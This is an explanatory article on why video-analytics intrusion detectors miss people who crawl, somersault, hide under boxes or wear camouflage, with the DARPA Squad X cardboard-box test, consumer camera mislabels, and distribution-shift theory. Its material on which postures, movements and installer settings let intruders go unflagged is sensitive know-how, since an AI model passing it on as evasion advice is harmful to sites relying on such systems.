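# Why camera-based intrusion detection misses people who behave unexpectedly

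## How a camera system decides that someone has intruded

A perimeter intrusion detection system, installed along the boundary of a site such as a solar plant, warehouse or industrial site, raises an alarm when an unauthorised person or object moves in a protected area. Many of these systems use software that analyses video from fixed cameras and alerts a guard when something appears to have entered. The system can raise a false alarm when there is no intrusion, or miss an intrusion by raising no alarm. Older software looked only for movement. Newer products add a person detector, a trained model that marks each person it finds in an image and gives each detection a score. Person detectors reduce the false alarms set off by wind and animals, but they can miss a person who crawls, rolls, hides behind an object or wears a disguise, because few or none of their training images showed people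 doing such things.

### What counts as an intrusion

Lohani, Crispim-Junior and colleagues (2022) surveyed the field in *Perimeter Intrusion Detection by Video Surveillance* and found that earlier work had defined "intrusion" vaguely. They define an object as intruding in a video frame when it belongs to a non-authorised class (person, car, truck), it is moving, the centre of the box around it lies inside the protected area, and the frame falls within the prohibited hours. All four conditions must hold, so a parked car does not count as an intruder, and neither does a guard at noon if the site is closed only at night.

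The condition on class causes the most trouble because nobody can list every kind of object that might turn up at a fence. Lohani and colleagues therefore suggest that the user list what may enter, such as small animals, and treat everything else as unauthorised. Most of the research they reviewed instead focuses on detecting people. A system built that way counts only what its detector marks as a person, rather than anything not on the permitted list, so it registers no intruder when the detector misses someone.

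### Camera and motion detection

Suppose someone climbs an outer fence at night and starts across a sterile zone, a strip between two fences where nobody should be. A camera films the strip, in most systems at 5 to 25 frames a second. Even at this stage, the person may not be visible in the frames. An ordinary camera needs lamps at night, and fog or rain shortens its range. A thermal camera works in darkness, but Lohani and colleagues estimate that it costs at least six times as much as a colour camera, and it shows little contrast when the person and the ground are at nearly the same temperature.

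A system can also miss people who are far from the camera, because they appear too small in the image. In its September 2025 manual for AXIS Object Analytics, the camera maker Axis says a person must take up at least 4% of the image height to be detected, and recommends at least 8%. In an image 1,080 lines high, that is about 43 and 86 lines. A person on all fours is perhaps half as tall as when standing, so the system will probably stop detecting them at a shorter distance.

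The next stage takes in the frames and puts out patches of changed pixels. The simplest method, frame differencing, subtracts each frame from the one before and keeps the pixels whose brightness changed by more than a set amount. It is cheap, but it leaves holes where the inside of a moving object looks the same in both frames. Background subtraction compares the current frame with a stored picture of the empty scene instead. Light, weather and seasons alter the scene, so the software has to keep updating that picture. A common rule is

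new background = (1 − α) × old background + α × current frame,

where α is a small number. The rule has an awkward consequence: anything that stops moving slowly becomes background. Keenfinity's *How to use IVA Pro Perimeter for Professional Intrusion Detection*, a technical note on a product for Bosch cameras, confirms that the product treats a motionless object as background after a time that the installer can set.

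Another method, optical flow, estimates where each part of an image has moved a few frames later. None of these methods works well when a person moves straight toward the camera, because few pixels change from frame to frame. Background subtraction also works less well when a person's clothing resembles the ground.

Anything missed at this stage can also be missed at the next. Frigate, an open-source recorder for security cameras, groups changed pixels and sends that part of the frame to the object detector. It also sends the areas around objects it is already following, and occasionally stationary objects. A person who has just entered the frame and changes too few pixels may therefore never reach the detector.

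### Why manufacturers added trained classifiers

Motion detection responds to anything that moves, and many things move outdoors. Axis still offers a motion-only mode and warns that animals, swaying foliage, flags and shadows will trigger it. The British Home Office's i-LIDS footage of two sterile zones, which researchers use to test these systems, includes foxes, bats, rabbits, drifting plastic waste and the shadow of the fence. Somebody has to check each alarm, which soon becomes expensive when alarms go straight to a monitoring centre.

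Unlike motion detection, a trained classifier checks whether the moving object is a person or a vehicle. If it is neither, the system raises no alarm. Axis' *AI in video analytics* (2021), a white paper for buyers, claims that this kind of analysis produces very few false alarms but acknowledges that it may miss important events when the scene does not meet the stated preconditions. Both effects occur because the system rejects whatever does not resemble the people in its training images, which can include a person in an odd posture or behind a box.

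Current products make this trade-off in different ways. According to Keenfinity, one Bosch product, IVA Pro Buildings, relies on neural networks alone and detects only upright people. IVA Pro Perimeter originally used optical flow and background subtraction so that it would detect crawling or camouflaged intruders, and its newer generation adds a neural detector to those methods. Bosch (2024) announced the combined version in an October release note, promising higher sensitivity and fewer false alarms with no loss in detection of crawling or rolling intruders, but gave no measurements to support this.

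Axis says that people must move in a somewhat upright position for its "machine learning" cameras, where engineers choose the visual features by hand, but not for its "deep learning" cameras, where training also finds the features. Hikvision, another large manufacturer, credits "large-scale AI models" for its current perimeter products. Researchers disclose more about their systems' components. *Zero-Shot Retail Theft Detection via Orchestrated Vision Models* (2026) describes a shop surveillance system that uses YOLO11s, a small member of a widely used family of detectors that process a whole frame in one pass.

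### How developers train a person detector

Developers collect images, and people draw a box around every person in them. The boxed people are the positive examples, and the rest of each image supplies negative ones. The model is a neural network, a long chain of arithmetic with adjustable numbers. Keenfinity estimates that a typical image network has roughly 20 million of these numbers. For each training image, the network computes boxes and scores. The training program compares these with the hand-drawn boxes, calculates how a small change in each number would affect the error, and adjusts every number slightly to reduce the error. Over many repetitions, the scores rise where the labelled people are and fall elsewhere.

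The developers then test the model in the field and on images that were not used in training, and collect more data if the results are poor. Once they are satisfied, they stop changing the model's parameters. Axis stresses in its white paper that the product does not keep learning after installation, so a camera that has been pointed at the same fence for five years is no better at detecting people there than when it was installed.

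The network learns whatever separates labelled people from their surroundings in its training images, without being given a definition of a person. The training distribution is the range of situations those images came from and how often each occurs. If nine in ten of the people in the images are walking, the network has trained mostly on walkers. Distribution shift is a difference between the situations a model trained on and those it is used in, such as a new camera height, snow, or people who crawl. A situation that is very rare or absent in the training distribution is out-of-distribution. Frigate's *Object Detectors* tells users that the best accuracy comes from a model trained on images that look like security footage, ideally from their own cameras.

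### What the confidence score means

For each frame, the detector outputs a list of boxes, each with its corner coordinates, a class label such as "person", and a confidence score, usually between 0 and 1. *Tracking the Unseen* (2026), a study of how to follow objects that disappear behind others, describes a typical setup. Its detector, YOLO11, discards every box that scores below 0.50. Where two boxes overlap heavily, it also deletes the lower-scoring one, since both probably mark the same object.

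On images like those the developers used for training and checking, nine in ten detections with a score of 0.9 may turn out to be people, but that proportion is not guaranteed to hold at a different site or with a different kind of behaviour. When Lohani and colleagues tested a system by Nayak and colleagues that accepted any detection scoring above 0.25, it repeatedly marked a vertical signboard as a person. A person in an unfamiliar posture may score lower than the signboard did.

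### From a detection to an alarm

A single detection is weak evidence, so the system next tries to link the boxes from successive frames into one track per moving object. A typical tracker predicts where each box will appear next and matches the prediction to the nearest new detection. It can bridge short gaps. For example, the shop system keeps a lost person's track for 30 frames, about a second at its frame rate. If the gap lasts longer, the system treats the returning person as someone new and restarts any timer. Nayak's system often lost a person from one frame to the next and then found them again, so it raised a series of separate alarms for one intrusion. Under a rule that requires continuous tracking, the same interruptions could delay or prevent the alarm.

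Frigate's *Filters* gives an example in which the user sets a minimum score of 0.6 for single frames and a threshold of 0.85 for the whole track. The software compares that threshold with the median of the track's scores so far.

| Frame | Detector's score | Score the software counts | Median so far | Person reported? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.0 (padded with two zeros) | No |
| 2 | 0.55 | 0 (below the minimum) | 0.0 (padded with one zero) | No |
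| 3 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.70 | No |

The example's median does not pass 0.85 until the fourth frame. The rule filters out a leaf that briefly resembles a person. But someone who scores 0.7 in every frame while crossing the strip also never counts as a person, even though the detector found them each time.

The system then filters the tracks by size, shape and location, and passes on those that look plausible. Lohani and colleagues complain that little has been published about this step because manufacturers keep their methods confidential, but product manuals describe some of it. Frigate lets the user set a maximum ratio of width to height. At a maximum of 1.0, the software discards every box that is wider than it is tall, including those around most people lying side-on to the camera. Bosch's *Professional Intrusion Detection with IVA Pro Perimeter* (2024) lists a "strong" noise-suppression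 setting that keeps only upright persons and vehicles. An installer who chooses this setting to stop false alarms from foxes can therefore switch off the detection of people who aren't upright, which is what the customer bought the product for. Filtering by size alone doesn't solve the problem, because a crawling person and a dog are too close in size to tell apart reliably.

The system must also locate the person. Lohani and colleagues use the centre of the box around an object as its location, while the Axis and Bosch products by default check whether a person's feet are inside the zone. When something hides the feet, the Axis software assumes a position for them. If that position is outside the zone the installer drew, the system raises no alarm, even though it detected the person correctly.

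The alarm rule then turns the surviving tracks into a yes or no for each frame, and the system sends an alarm when the answer changes from no to yes. Rules often set a minimum duration. One system in the 2022 survey requires two seconds of movement towards the target, another requires three tracked frames, and Axis asks for at least two seconds of motion within the scene. A system does not report a person who is in view for less than its minimum.

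In the last step, a human operator receives a short clip with frames from before and after the alarm and decides whether to send anyone. The operator may mistake a distant crawling figure for an animal and dismiss a true alarm. Operators can also reject false alarms, but they usually cannot catch a person the system missed, because they receive no clip of that person.

### Moving the alarm threshold

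The alarm threshold is the score above which the system reports a detection, and installers usually tune it by hand at the site. Two measures describe the result. The detection rate, also called recall, is the share of intrusions that raise an alarm. Precision is the share of alarms that are for real intrusions.

An invented example shows the trade-off between detection rate and precision, the share of alarms that are real. Suppose 20 people cross a test strip over a month. At a threshold of 0.5, the system catches 19 of them and raises 76 false alarms, so its detection rate is 95% and its precision is 20%. At 0.8, it catches 14 and raises 6 false alarms, so both figures are 70%. The right threshold depends on how serious a miss would be and how many false alarms the guards can handle. Precision also depends on how often people intrude. At a site with one intrusion a year and one false alarm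 a week, precision is about 2%, even if the system catches the intruder.

Lohani and colleagues report that designers generally prefer to catch every intrusion, even if that means some false alarms, while customers still insist on a minimum precision. Installers are therefore under pressure to raise the threshold after a windy week of false alarms. The system then starts to miss people with middling scores first, namely those who are distant, partly hidden or oddly posed.

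Lowering the score threshold again lets the system detect those people, but not anyone for whom the detector produced no box or a score near zero, or who never passed the motion stage. Axis advises sites that cannot be sure of meeting every precondition against using object classification as the only alarm trigger, and accepts that this will lead to more false alarms.

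## The Marines who were not detected, and other recorded failures

Probably the best-known failure of a person detector happened in a military test for Squad X, a programme to equip foot patrols with robots and sensors that would warn them of threats. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the Pentagon's research agency, ran the programme. Phil Root, the Army officer who managed it, described the test to Paul Scharre, a former Army Ranger and Pentagon policy analyst, who retold it in his book *Four Battlegrounds* (2023).

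### Six days of training and a game

Scharre explained in Task and Purpose's *Marines outwitted an AI security camera by hiding in a cardboard box* that DARPA wanted a system that could identify people in complex urban surroundings and sense anyone approaching a squad. Root thought people were harder to recognise than vehicles. He told Scharre that a tank looks like a tank even when it moves, but a person looks different when walking, standing or carrying a weapon. To give the developers examples, a squad of Marines walked around in front of the system for six days.

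On the seventh day, Root turned the test into a game, according to Business Insider's *Marines fooled a DARPA robot by hiding in a cardboard box* (2023). The Marines put the robot in the middle of a traffic circle and tried to get close enough to touch it before it detected them. Eight Marines took part, and Root said "not a single one got detected". Two somersaulted for 300 metres. Two more hid under a cardboard box, and Root remembered hearing them giggle the whole way. Another stripped a fir tree and walked behind it with little more than his smile showing.

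The pair would have needed ten minutes to somersault 300 metres at half a metre a second, which is only a guess at their pace. A camera recording five frames a second would have taken 3,000 pictures in that time. For much of the approach, they may have been too far away for any detector to find. Distance cannot explain a miss in the last few metres, however, if they got that far. Root's rules for the game imply that they did, but he is quoted as saying only that nobody was detected.

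Scharre blames the training data: the system had learned from people walking in plain view, and it met people doing something else.

### How far the sources can be trusted

The whole story depends on what Root told Scharre. The press reports that spread it in January 2023 add little independent support because they draw on Scharre's book. Several rely on excerpts that Shashank Joshi, defence editor of The Economist, had posted on Twitter.

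Details also changed as the story was retold. Task and Purpose and PetaPixel's *U.S. Marines Outsmart AI Security Cameras by Hiding in a Cardboard Box* (2023) described a security camera. Business Insider described robots and illustrated its article with a 2015 photograph of Spot, a four-legged machine with no known connection to the test. HotHardware's *Marines Fooled A DARPA Robot With A Hilarious Metal Gear Solid Trick* also described a robot. In June, *The AI Battlefield* (2023), an article from Scharre's old university, WashU, called the device a "sensor" and changed the six days of training to a week and the 300 metres to 300 yards.

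The robot and the camera may be the same device. Root spoke of touching "this robot", and DARPA's *With Squad X, Dismounted Units Partner with AI to Dominate Battlespace* (2019) describes an experiment in which ground and air robots carried various combinations of cameras, ground radar and electronic surveillance tools, some of them simulated. It is unknown whether the robot on the traffic circle carried the same equipment. If it had radar as well as a camera, the Marines evaded more than a camera system, and the case is weaker evidence about camera software in particular.

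The closest thing to official confirmation is an email from a DARPA spokesperson to Business Insider. The spokesperson had not read the book, but wrote that the passage "appears to reference" an early prototype test in Squad X Core Technologies, the part of the programme that developed new components. In the next experiment, the spokesperson wrote, the team's detection ability "exceeded expectations in a far more challenging environment". The spokesperson gave no figures and did not say whether anyone in that experiment rolled, hid or carried a tree, so the email does not show that DARPA had fixed the problem.

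Still, the email is evidence that such a test took place, and Root had no obvious reason to invent an embarrassing failure in a programme he managed. The system probably did perform badly that day, but the details are less certain.

DARPA does not appear to have published a technical report on the test, and its news releases from the period describe successes. *Squad X Improves Situational Awareness, Coordination for Dismounted Units* (2018) describes Marines at Twentynine Palms, a base in the Californian desert, using robots to find enemy positions before the enemy notices them. The 2019 release quotes a Marine staff sergeant who valued such experiments because they let Marines see what the technology could do and "what it can't do", but it includes no example of something the technology couldn't do.

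The year of the test is also uncertain. DARPA announced the first contracts in *Squad X Core Technologies Takes First Steps toward Improving Capabilities* (2015), and Marine Corps Times' *31st MEU tests artificial intelligence sensing gear* (2021) reported in February 2021 that the programme was on its last experiments. A test of an "early prototype" presumably took place between those dates. A fir tree would be unusual in the desert at Twentynine Palms, so it is doubtful that the test was the 2018 experiment there, which also lasted a week. Press reports call Root a deputy director at DARPA, a post he held from June 2019 to February 2022, according to DARPA's *Philip Root*. That does not date the test, because the title may have been the one he held when he spoke to Scharre.

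### What nobody outside the programme knows

The detection model, sensors, alarm threshold, false-alarm rate and supplier are all unknown. DARPA gave first-phase contracts to nine organisations, but the one whose system the Marines evaded isn't named in any of the accounts.

These gaps limit what a buyer of security cameras can learn from the case. Root does not say whether the somersaulting pair scored just below the alarm threshold, so that a lower setting would have caught them, or whether the detector drew no box around them at all. The number of false alarms during the week is also unknown, so no one can judge whether the developers had chosen a strict threshold to limit them.

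Scharre's explanation has a more serious gap, which is that no published account mentions a Marine who simply walked up to the robot on the seventh day. If the system would have missed him too, then the somersaults and the box had little to do with the result, and the prototype was just poor at finding people. The excerpts also describe the methods of only five of the eight Marines. If any of the other three walked up undisguised, that would weaken the explanation. Scharre's inference about the cause of the eight misses Root reported is reasonable, but the game did not test it.

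Scharre told Task and Purpose that AI was advancing rapidly and that the test did not indicate what it could do in 2023. Given the programme's dates, the detector is now at least five years old and may be closer to ten. But he thought there would always be unusual cases that an algorithm handles badly, and that an opponent could look for them.

### Marines in camouflage

Root described a second experiment in *AI and Attack Radios Teach DARPA Unexpected Lessons*, an article from AFCEA, a military communications association. This time, drones carried the AI, which had to identify Marines wearing several types of camouflage uniform in various environments. In some cases, the uniforms made the Marines blend into the background.

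The article does not report how many Marines the software missed, which uniforms hid them best, how high the drones flew or whether a human observer would have missed the same Marines in the same pictures. The last omission matters because failing to detect people whom a human would also miss is a different problem from failing to detect people giggling under a cardboard box, whom a human would notice.

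The case is still useful because nobody in it behaved strangely. Marines normally wear camouflage uniforms in the field. The uniforms are unusual only to a developer whose training images come from elsewhere, and Root noted that companies usually train their systems on their own data or on public data. He wanted the Defense Department to collect and own footage from its exercises and supply it to industry. The team had gathered nearly a terabyte of data in its final experiment alone, and he argued that each company would otherwise have to find the same uniforms and terrain at great expense. His proposal would help with clothing and places that have already been filmed, but it would not have helped systems detect the man with the fir tree unless the earlier footage had included a similar disguise.

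### Home cameras that take people for animals

Both Squad X cases come from experiments, where the organisers knew that people were there to be found. In ordinary use a miss is much harder to document, because the system sends no alert and nobody may ever look at the footage. Householders do notice wrong alerts on their phones, so reports from homes are mostly about false alarms and wrong labels. The small number of plain misses reported is no guide to how often misses occur.

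Scott Calvert of the Wall Street Journal collected several of these errors in a May 2026 report, which also ran in the Hindustan Times as *Are Those Brake Lights or a House on Fire?*. The cameras send their owners a written description of what they filmed, instead of just an alert that something moved. A Blink camera owner in Florida received an alert about a brown bear in her yard when the camera had filmed her sweeping her screened porch in brown sportswear.

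No cause was recorded for the wrong label in this case. The colour of her clothes, her posture as she swept, or the porch screen in front of her may have misled the software, but nobody repeated the scene in different clothes to find out. Calvert also writes that cameras have labelled people as turkeys, but he gives no example to examine. "Bear" seems to be a common mistake. Users told him of bear alerts triggered by a raccoon, a dog and a fluttering flag.

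The Florida camera detected its owner and sent an alert, although it labelled her a bear. A perimeter system that reports only people and vehicles would have discarded the "bear", and the woman could have crossed the protected area without an alarm. With the list of permitted objects that Lohani and colleagues suggest, a bear would still have set off the alarm, as long as the only animals on the list were small ones.

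A wrong label can also change how the person reading the alert responds. The Florida owner was not greatly alarmed by an alert about a bear. A Ring customer on Long Island, alerted to a dark-coloured bear on the paving, worried that it might really be a person, because the two can have similar proportions, but the video showed a fat raccoon.

Some of the errors were false alarms about harmless behaviour. The Florida owner once received an alert that a person was jumping from the roof of a house. She remembers standing up quickly on the porch to grab a hose or a broom. The software recognised a person but got the action wrong, perhaps because the porch screen distorted the picture, though that too is a guess. Another time, the camera mistook her niece's reflection in a glass door for somebody standing outside, and the owner thought a burglar was trying to get in.

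Not every disguise worked. In Maine, a Blink customer put on a mask of Pennywise, the clown from the horror films, and stared into the camera. The alert correctly described a person standing on the porch and looking around. This was one man in front of one camera, and a mask leaves the outline of an upright body visible, so the result is weak evidence about whether a camera would detect someone under a box.

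Readers cannot tell from the report how common any of these errors are, because a dozen strange alerts could come from a product that errs once a year or once a day. Wyze, another camera maker, says it has more than 13 million users and that its descriptions are usually accurate. Ring says more than 100 million Ring and Blink devices are active, but does not disclose how many of their owners use the AI descriptions.

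### Alarms on harmless behaviour in shops

Private security firms in Uruguay described the effect of such false alarms in El Observador's *Las disuasiones de robos que la IA hoy ya permite en Uruguay*. Older shop systems raised an alert when a customer took a product from the shelf, looked at it and put it back. These useless alerts became so frequent that the shops eventually switched the systems off, so the systems could no longer detect thieves either.

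The newer software looks for a sequence: a person looks over the top of the shelves, looks to both sides, takes the product and hides it. Prosegur, a firm that operates in 34 countries, says that of every 1,000 such sequences its system identified abroad, 900 ended in theft. If that is accurate, the system's precision is 90%. The figure does not show what share of thieves the system detects, because it leaves out those who never performed the sequence. Prosegur also says that 90% of those who go on to take the product first raise their heads to look over the shelves. If the software requires that movement, it will miss at least the remaining 10%. Both figures come from the company, and the second is reliable only if Prosegur also found the thieves who did not look up.

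According to the same account, a pushchair triggers the highest alert in clothes shops because people who bring one steal "by far" the most. The article gives no figures for this. Most parents with pushchairs are presumably there to buy clothes, and staff would be checking on them only because they brought a pushchair.

Spotter, which monitors the perimeters of buildings, says that its models use a person's posture, speed and path to pick out people who climb, crawl or wander erratically. An ordinary person detector may miss such behaviour, but Spotter gives no test result to support its claim. On large sites, newer thermal systems can detect movement 500 metres away and classify what moved. The operator's screen shows "dog 99%" or "human", and the firm sends a patrol car at once only for a human. If the software labelled a crawling intruder as a dog, the firm would not send a car at once.

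## Why a detector trained on ordinary walking misses other behaviour

Scharre explains the Squad X test by saying that the system was trained on people walking and then tested on people somersaulting. His explanation informally describes distribution shift. A formal version shows that training guarantees very little about detecting people who behave unusually, and it shows what evidence would count against the explanation.

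### What training minimises

The training program expresses the detector's error on each image as a number, the loss. Write f for the detector, x for an image, y for its correct labels and ℓ(f(x), y) for the loss. Training searches for the detector with the lowest average loss over the training distribution P:

R_P(f) = average of ℓ(f(x), y) over examples drawn from P.

A site owner needs a low R_Q(f), where Q is the distribution of situations the camera meets in use. *A Survey on Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2024) counts any difference between P and Q as distribution shift. By that standard, almost every installation involves a shift, since no site looks exactly like the training images. Many of these shifts presumably do little harm.

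Splitting the average by behaviour shows where the harm can come from. If people only ever walk or crawl, then

R_P(f) = (share of walkers in P) × (average loss on walkers) + (share of crawlers in P) × (average loss on crawlers).

Training lowers the detector's average error over the people in its training images. If none of them are crawling, errors on crawling people don't count toward that average, so training doesn't directly constrain how the detector handles them. If one person in a thousand is crawling, the constraint is weak, because a small improvement on walkers lowers the average as much as a large improvement on crawlers.

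The same survey points out that no model can generalise to situations completely unlike its training data. Crawling is a milder case, because a crawling person still has a head, hands and clothes. A detector trained on walkers may well detect them, but its training doesn't guarantee this.

### Equal test scores, different behaviour

Two detectors can score the same on people walking but differ completely on people crawling if the training data do not determine how a detector treats crawling. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified when it could return many different models that do equally well on data like the training data. The procedure cannot select the model that will also work on other kinds of data.

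The simplest illustration comes from epidemics. Early in an outbreak, infections grow at a rate of β − 1/D, where β measures how easily the disease spreads and D is how long a person stays infectious. Early case counts determine only this difference, so a fast-spreading disease with short infections fits the counts as well as a slower one with long infections. The two fits predict peaks that differ by orders of magnitude.

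Neural networks show a milder version of this. D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, on the same photographs with the same settings, varying only the random seed, which determines things like the starting values. On ordinary test photographs, the copies averaged 75.9% accuracy, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions, the average fell to 19.7% and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. A copy's score on ordinary photographs was a poor predictor of its score on pixelated ones.

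The spread grew more than twentyfold but remained small beside the 56-point drop that all the copies shared. So two detectors could differ completely on crawling people, but they probably won't if they differ only in their random seed. The experiment is also cautious, as D'Amour and colleagues acknowledge, because changing the seed explores only a few of the models that would have fitted the data.

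In a test closer to a camera buyer's situation, they trained ten classifiers to find eye disease in photographs of the retina, again changing only the random starting values. The classifiers' performance varied more on pictures from a type of camera absent from training than on the standard test set. Two classifiers whose scores were about equally reliable on the familiar cameras differed in reliability on the new one. By the same logic, a supplier that retrains a person detector could change how well it finds crawling people without changing its published accuracy, and neither the supplier nor the customer would notice unless someone tested crawling separately.

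### Upright shape as a shortcut

When several rules fit the training images, the network learns one of them. In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) call a rule a shortcut if it works on test images that resemble the training images but fails under other conditions. They trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training images, stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. The network scored well on new images arranged in the same way. When the experimenters moved the shapes, it did no better than guessing, because it had learned where the shapes were and ignored what they looked like.

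At least three features distinguished the stars from the moons in the images: the outline of the shape, its position, and the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller. Testing a model on any number of images from the same source can't show which of these features it uses.

In footage of people walking, almost everyone is taller than wide, with the head at the top and two legs below. A detector could rely on that arrangement to find nearly everyone in the footage, then give a low score to somebody on all fours. No published account shows that the Squad X system did this. Some evidence suggests that other detectors depend on the lower body. *Beyond Overall Accuracy* (2025) found that pedestrian detectors' performance fell most when something hid the hips, knees or ankles, and least when it hid parts of the head. Legs fill more of the picture than a head does, so the loss of visible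 area may explain part of that difference.

A shortcut can be the best rule available. Suppose that, out of every 100 low, long, dark shapes in the distant part of the training images, 99 are foxes and dogs and one is a person. If the picture is too coarse to separate them, the most accurate score for such a shape is about 0.01, so training rewards the detector for giving crawling people that score. D'Amour and colleagues distinguish such cases from underspecification and cite a skin-cancer classifier that relied on ink marks doctors had drawn around growths they already considered cancerous. Retraining with a different random seed would not remove such a cue. Adding crawling people to the training images would raise the score for all low, dark shapes, including foxes, and the site would get more false alarms.

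In a sharp picture, there may be a rule that finds both walkers and crawlers, but the network can do just as well on the training images with a rule that finds only walkers. A larger dataset would not necessarily change this. Geirhos and colleagues observe that very large datasets still contain systematic biases, and another million photographs of city streets would mostly add more upright people.

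### What a mathematical guarantee would look like

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved an upper limit on the errors a classifier makes after a shift. Their theorem covers classifiers that answer yes or no, so the detector has to be simplified to one that decides whether each patch of an image shows a person. Let S be the patches from ordinary footage and T the patches showing people crawling at the site. The classifier h has an error rate ε_S(h) on S. Its error rate on T, ε_T(h), is its miss rate on crawling people. With probability at least 1 − δ,

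ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + ½ d(S, T) + 4 √[(2V log(2m) + log(2/δ)) / m] + λ.

The error on ordinary footage, ε_S(h), is what a normal test measures, and it can be very low.

The divergence d(S, T) measures how differently classifiers can behave on the two kinds of patch. Any two classifiers the network could have become may disagree at different rates on S and on T. The divergence is twice the largest difference between those rates over all such pairs, so half of it lies between 0 and 1. If the network could have become two detectors that agree on every ordinary patch and disagree on every crawler, half the divergence is 1 and the theorem allows a miss rate of 100%, so underspecification is enough to make the guarantee useless.

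The square-root term is there because developers can only estimate the divergence, using m unlabelled patches of each kind. V measures how flexible the set of possible classifiers is. Keenfinity estimates that a typical image network has 20 million adjustable numbers, which gives a rough idea of how large V can be. If V is 20 million and m is one million, this term alone comes to about 96. An error rate can't exceed 1, so a limit that high doesn't constrain it.

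Finally, λ is the lowest combined error that any single classifier of this type could achieve on S and T. If a guard can easily see both the walkers and the crawlers in the footage, λ is probably small. If the night is too dark for anyone to make out a crawling figure, λ is large, and no amount of training on ordinary footage would help.

The proof compares h with h*, the classifier that achieves the combined error λ. The error rate of h on crawlers is at most that of h* plus the share of crawlers on which the two disagree. That share differs from the share of ordinary patches on which they disagree by at most half the divergence. Their disagreement on ordinary patches is in turn at most the sum of their error rates there. Combining these bounds gives the theorem, apart from the allowance for sampling.

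Even a much tighter formula would have a practical flaw, because someone has to supply the patches in T. The patches need no labels, but they must show the behaviour the detector will meet, and the developers lack that footage. Intruders can also change their behaviour, which would change the set of patches in T.

A detector may catch every person who crawls even when the theorem's upper limit on its miss rate is 100%. A limit that high offers little reassurance, but it doesn't mean the detector will fail. The only way to find out how the detector performs is to film people crawling and count how many it misses.

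### Why the system gives no warning

Most detectors have no way to report a shape they cannot identify, as a guard watching the screen could. In the usual arrangement, described in *What's in the Black Box?* (Miller, Moghadam and colleagues, 2022), the developers list the target classes, and everything else in the image, from trees to frisbees, is background. The detector scores each candidate region for every target class. *FindMeIfYouCan* (2025) explains that training teaches the detector to locate the listed classes and ignore the rest. It therefore returns the same empty list for an empty strip of grass as for a strip with an undetected person in it.

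Miller and colleagues examined two well-known detectors, Faster R-CNN and RetinaNet, to find the step at which they lost objects. On COCO, a public collection of everyday photographs with 80 classes of labelled objects, Faster R-CNN missed 28.8% of the objects and RetinaNet missed 32.7%.

| What went wrong | Share of misses, Faster R-CNN | Share of misses, RetinaNet |
|---|---|---|
| A box enclosed the object, but every class score was below 0.3 | about 58% | about 78% |
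| No candidate box enclosed the object | about 20% | about 6% |
| The object got the wrong class | about 12% | about 10% |
| A worse-placed box with a higher score displaced the right one | about 7% | about 7% |
| The detector moved a good box off the object | about 2.5% | about 0.1% |

The detector put a box around most of the missed objects but then classified the contents as background. The figures cover all 80 classes, so the proportions for people alone may differ.

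In a set of images where a person turned books, bottles and cups in front of a robot, misclassification became the main cause of missed detections. Its share of misses rose by 44 percentage points for Faster R-CNN and 55 for RetinaNet. Miller and colleagues suspect that the training images lacked those views, though they did not retrain the detectors to check. Similarly, a detector trained to recognise dogs might label a crawling person as a dog, while one trained to recognise only people might treat the person as background. A perimeter system that reports only people and vehicles would raise no alarm in either case.

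Incomplete labelling can make the problem worse. *Detecting the unknown in Object Detection* (2022) notes that people who label training images mark only some of the objects, and the unmarked ones become part of the background. If they overlook a man lying in long grass, the training program treats him as background and lowers the score for such shapes. A few such mistakes could do more harm than having no pictures of people lying down.

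*Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction* (Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch, 2026) calls these misses silent failures. Someone who tunes a system only in response to operators' complaints will fix the false alarms but not the misses.

### When the intruder chooses the behaviour

A high overall detection rate can hide a serious weakness, as an invented test shows. Suppose 99% of the test subjects are upright and the system detects 98% of them. The other 1% crawl, and it detects 30% of those. The overall detection rate is

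0.99 × 98% + 0.01 × 30% = 97.3%.

A buyer who reads "97.3%" on the data sheet has no reason to suspect a problem. If the system detected no crawlers at all, the figure would still be 97.0%. But an intruder who chooses to crawl has a 30% chance of being detected.

If crawlers make up 1% of the people in the test footage, raising detection of upright people from 98% to 98.7% improves the average detection rate about as much as raising detection of crawlers from 30% to 99%. If the first improvement takes a week and the second requires months of filming, a team judged on the average will choose the first.

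How much this matters depends on why people at the site behave differently from the test subjects. At a warehouse where maintenance staff often kneel or crawl under equipment, perhaps 5% of the people in view are low to the ground. With the same two detection rates, the average falls to 94.6%. This is called accidental shift, because the mixture of behaviours changes without anyone trying to defeat the system. The new average is still a fair summary of how the system will perform.

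An intruder can choose the behaviour that the system detects worst, so the relevant figure is the lowest detection rate among the behaviours available to them, rather than the 98% for walkers. They might find this weakness by accident, without knowing anything about neural networks, because people have always kept low to avoid being seen by guards.

Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) argue in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* that a basic question for any security analysis is whether the input comes from the usual distribution or the attacker chooses it. They also ask whether the attacker or the defender moves first. If the attacker must choose a method first, the defender can collect examples of it and train a new model. If the defender must move first, the model has to cope with whatever the attacker later thinks of, and its error rate on held-out test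 images may be no guide to how well it will do so.

A camera maker usually finishes training its detector before the product reaches the site, so an intruder can choose how to behave after the detector has been trained. After an attempted break-in, the developers can respond to the intruder's behaviour if someone recovers the footage and sends it to them. This is less likely when the detector misses the intruder, because no alarm prompts anyone to check the footage.

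The lowest detection rate in a test also covers only the behaviours the testers thought to try. In the invented example, they tried two and the lowest rate was 30%. A third might have given 10%, so the lowest measured rate is an optimistic estimate of the worst case. However, crawling is slow, and a person who takes five times as long to cross a strip gives the detector five times as many frames in which to find them. This is accounted for only if the detection rate is measured over whole crossings rather than single frames.

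### How the explanation could turn out to be wrong

People can explain any failure as distribution shift if they use the term loosely. For example, a manufacturer might say that a person its detector missed was out-of-distribution, and cite the miss as evidence. That explanation is empty because no possible result could count against it.

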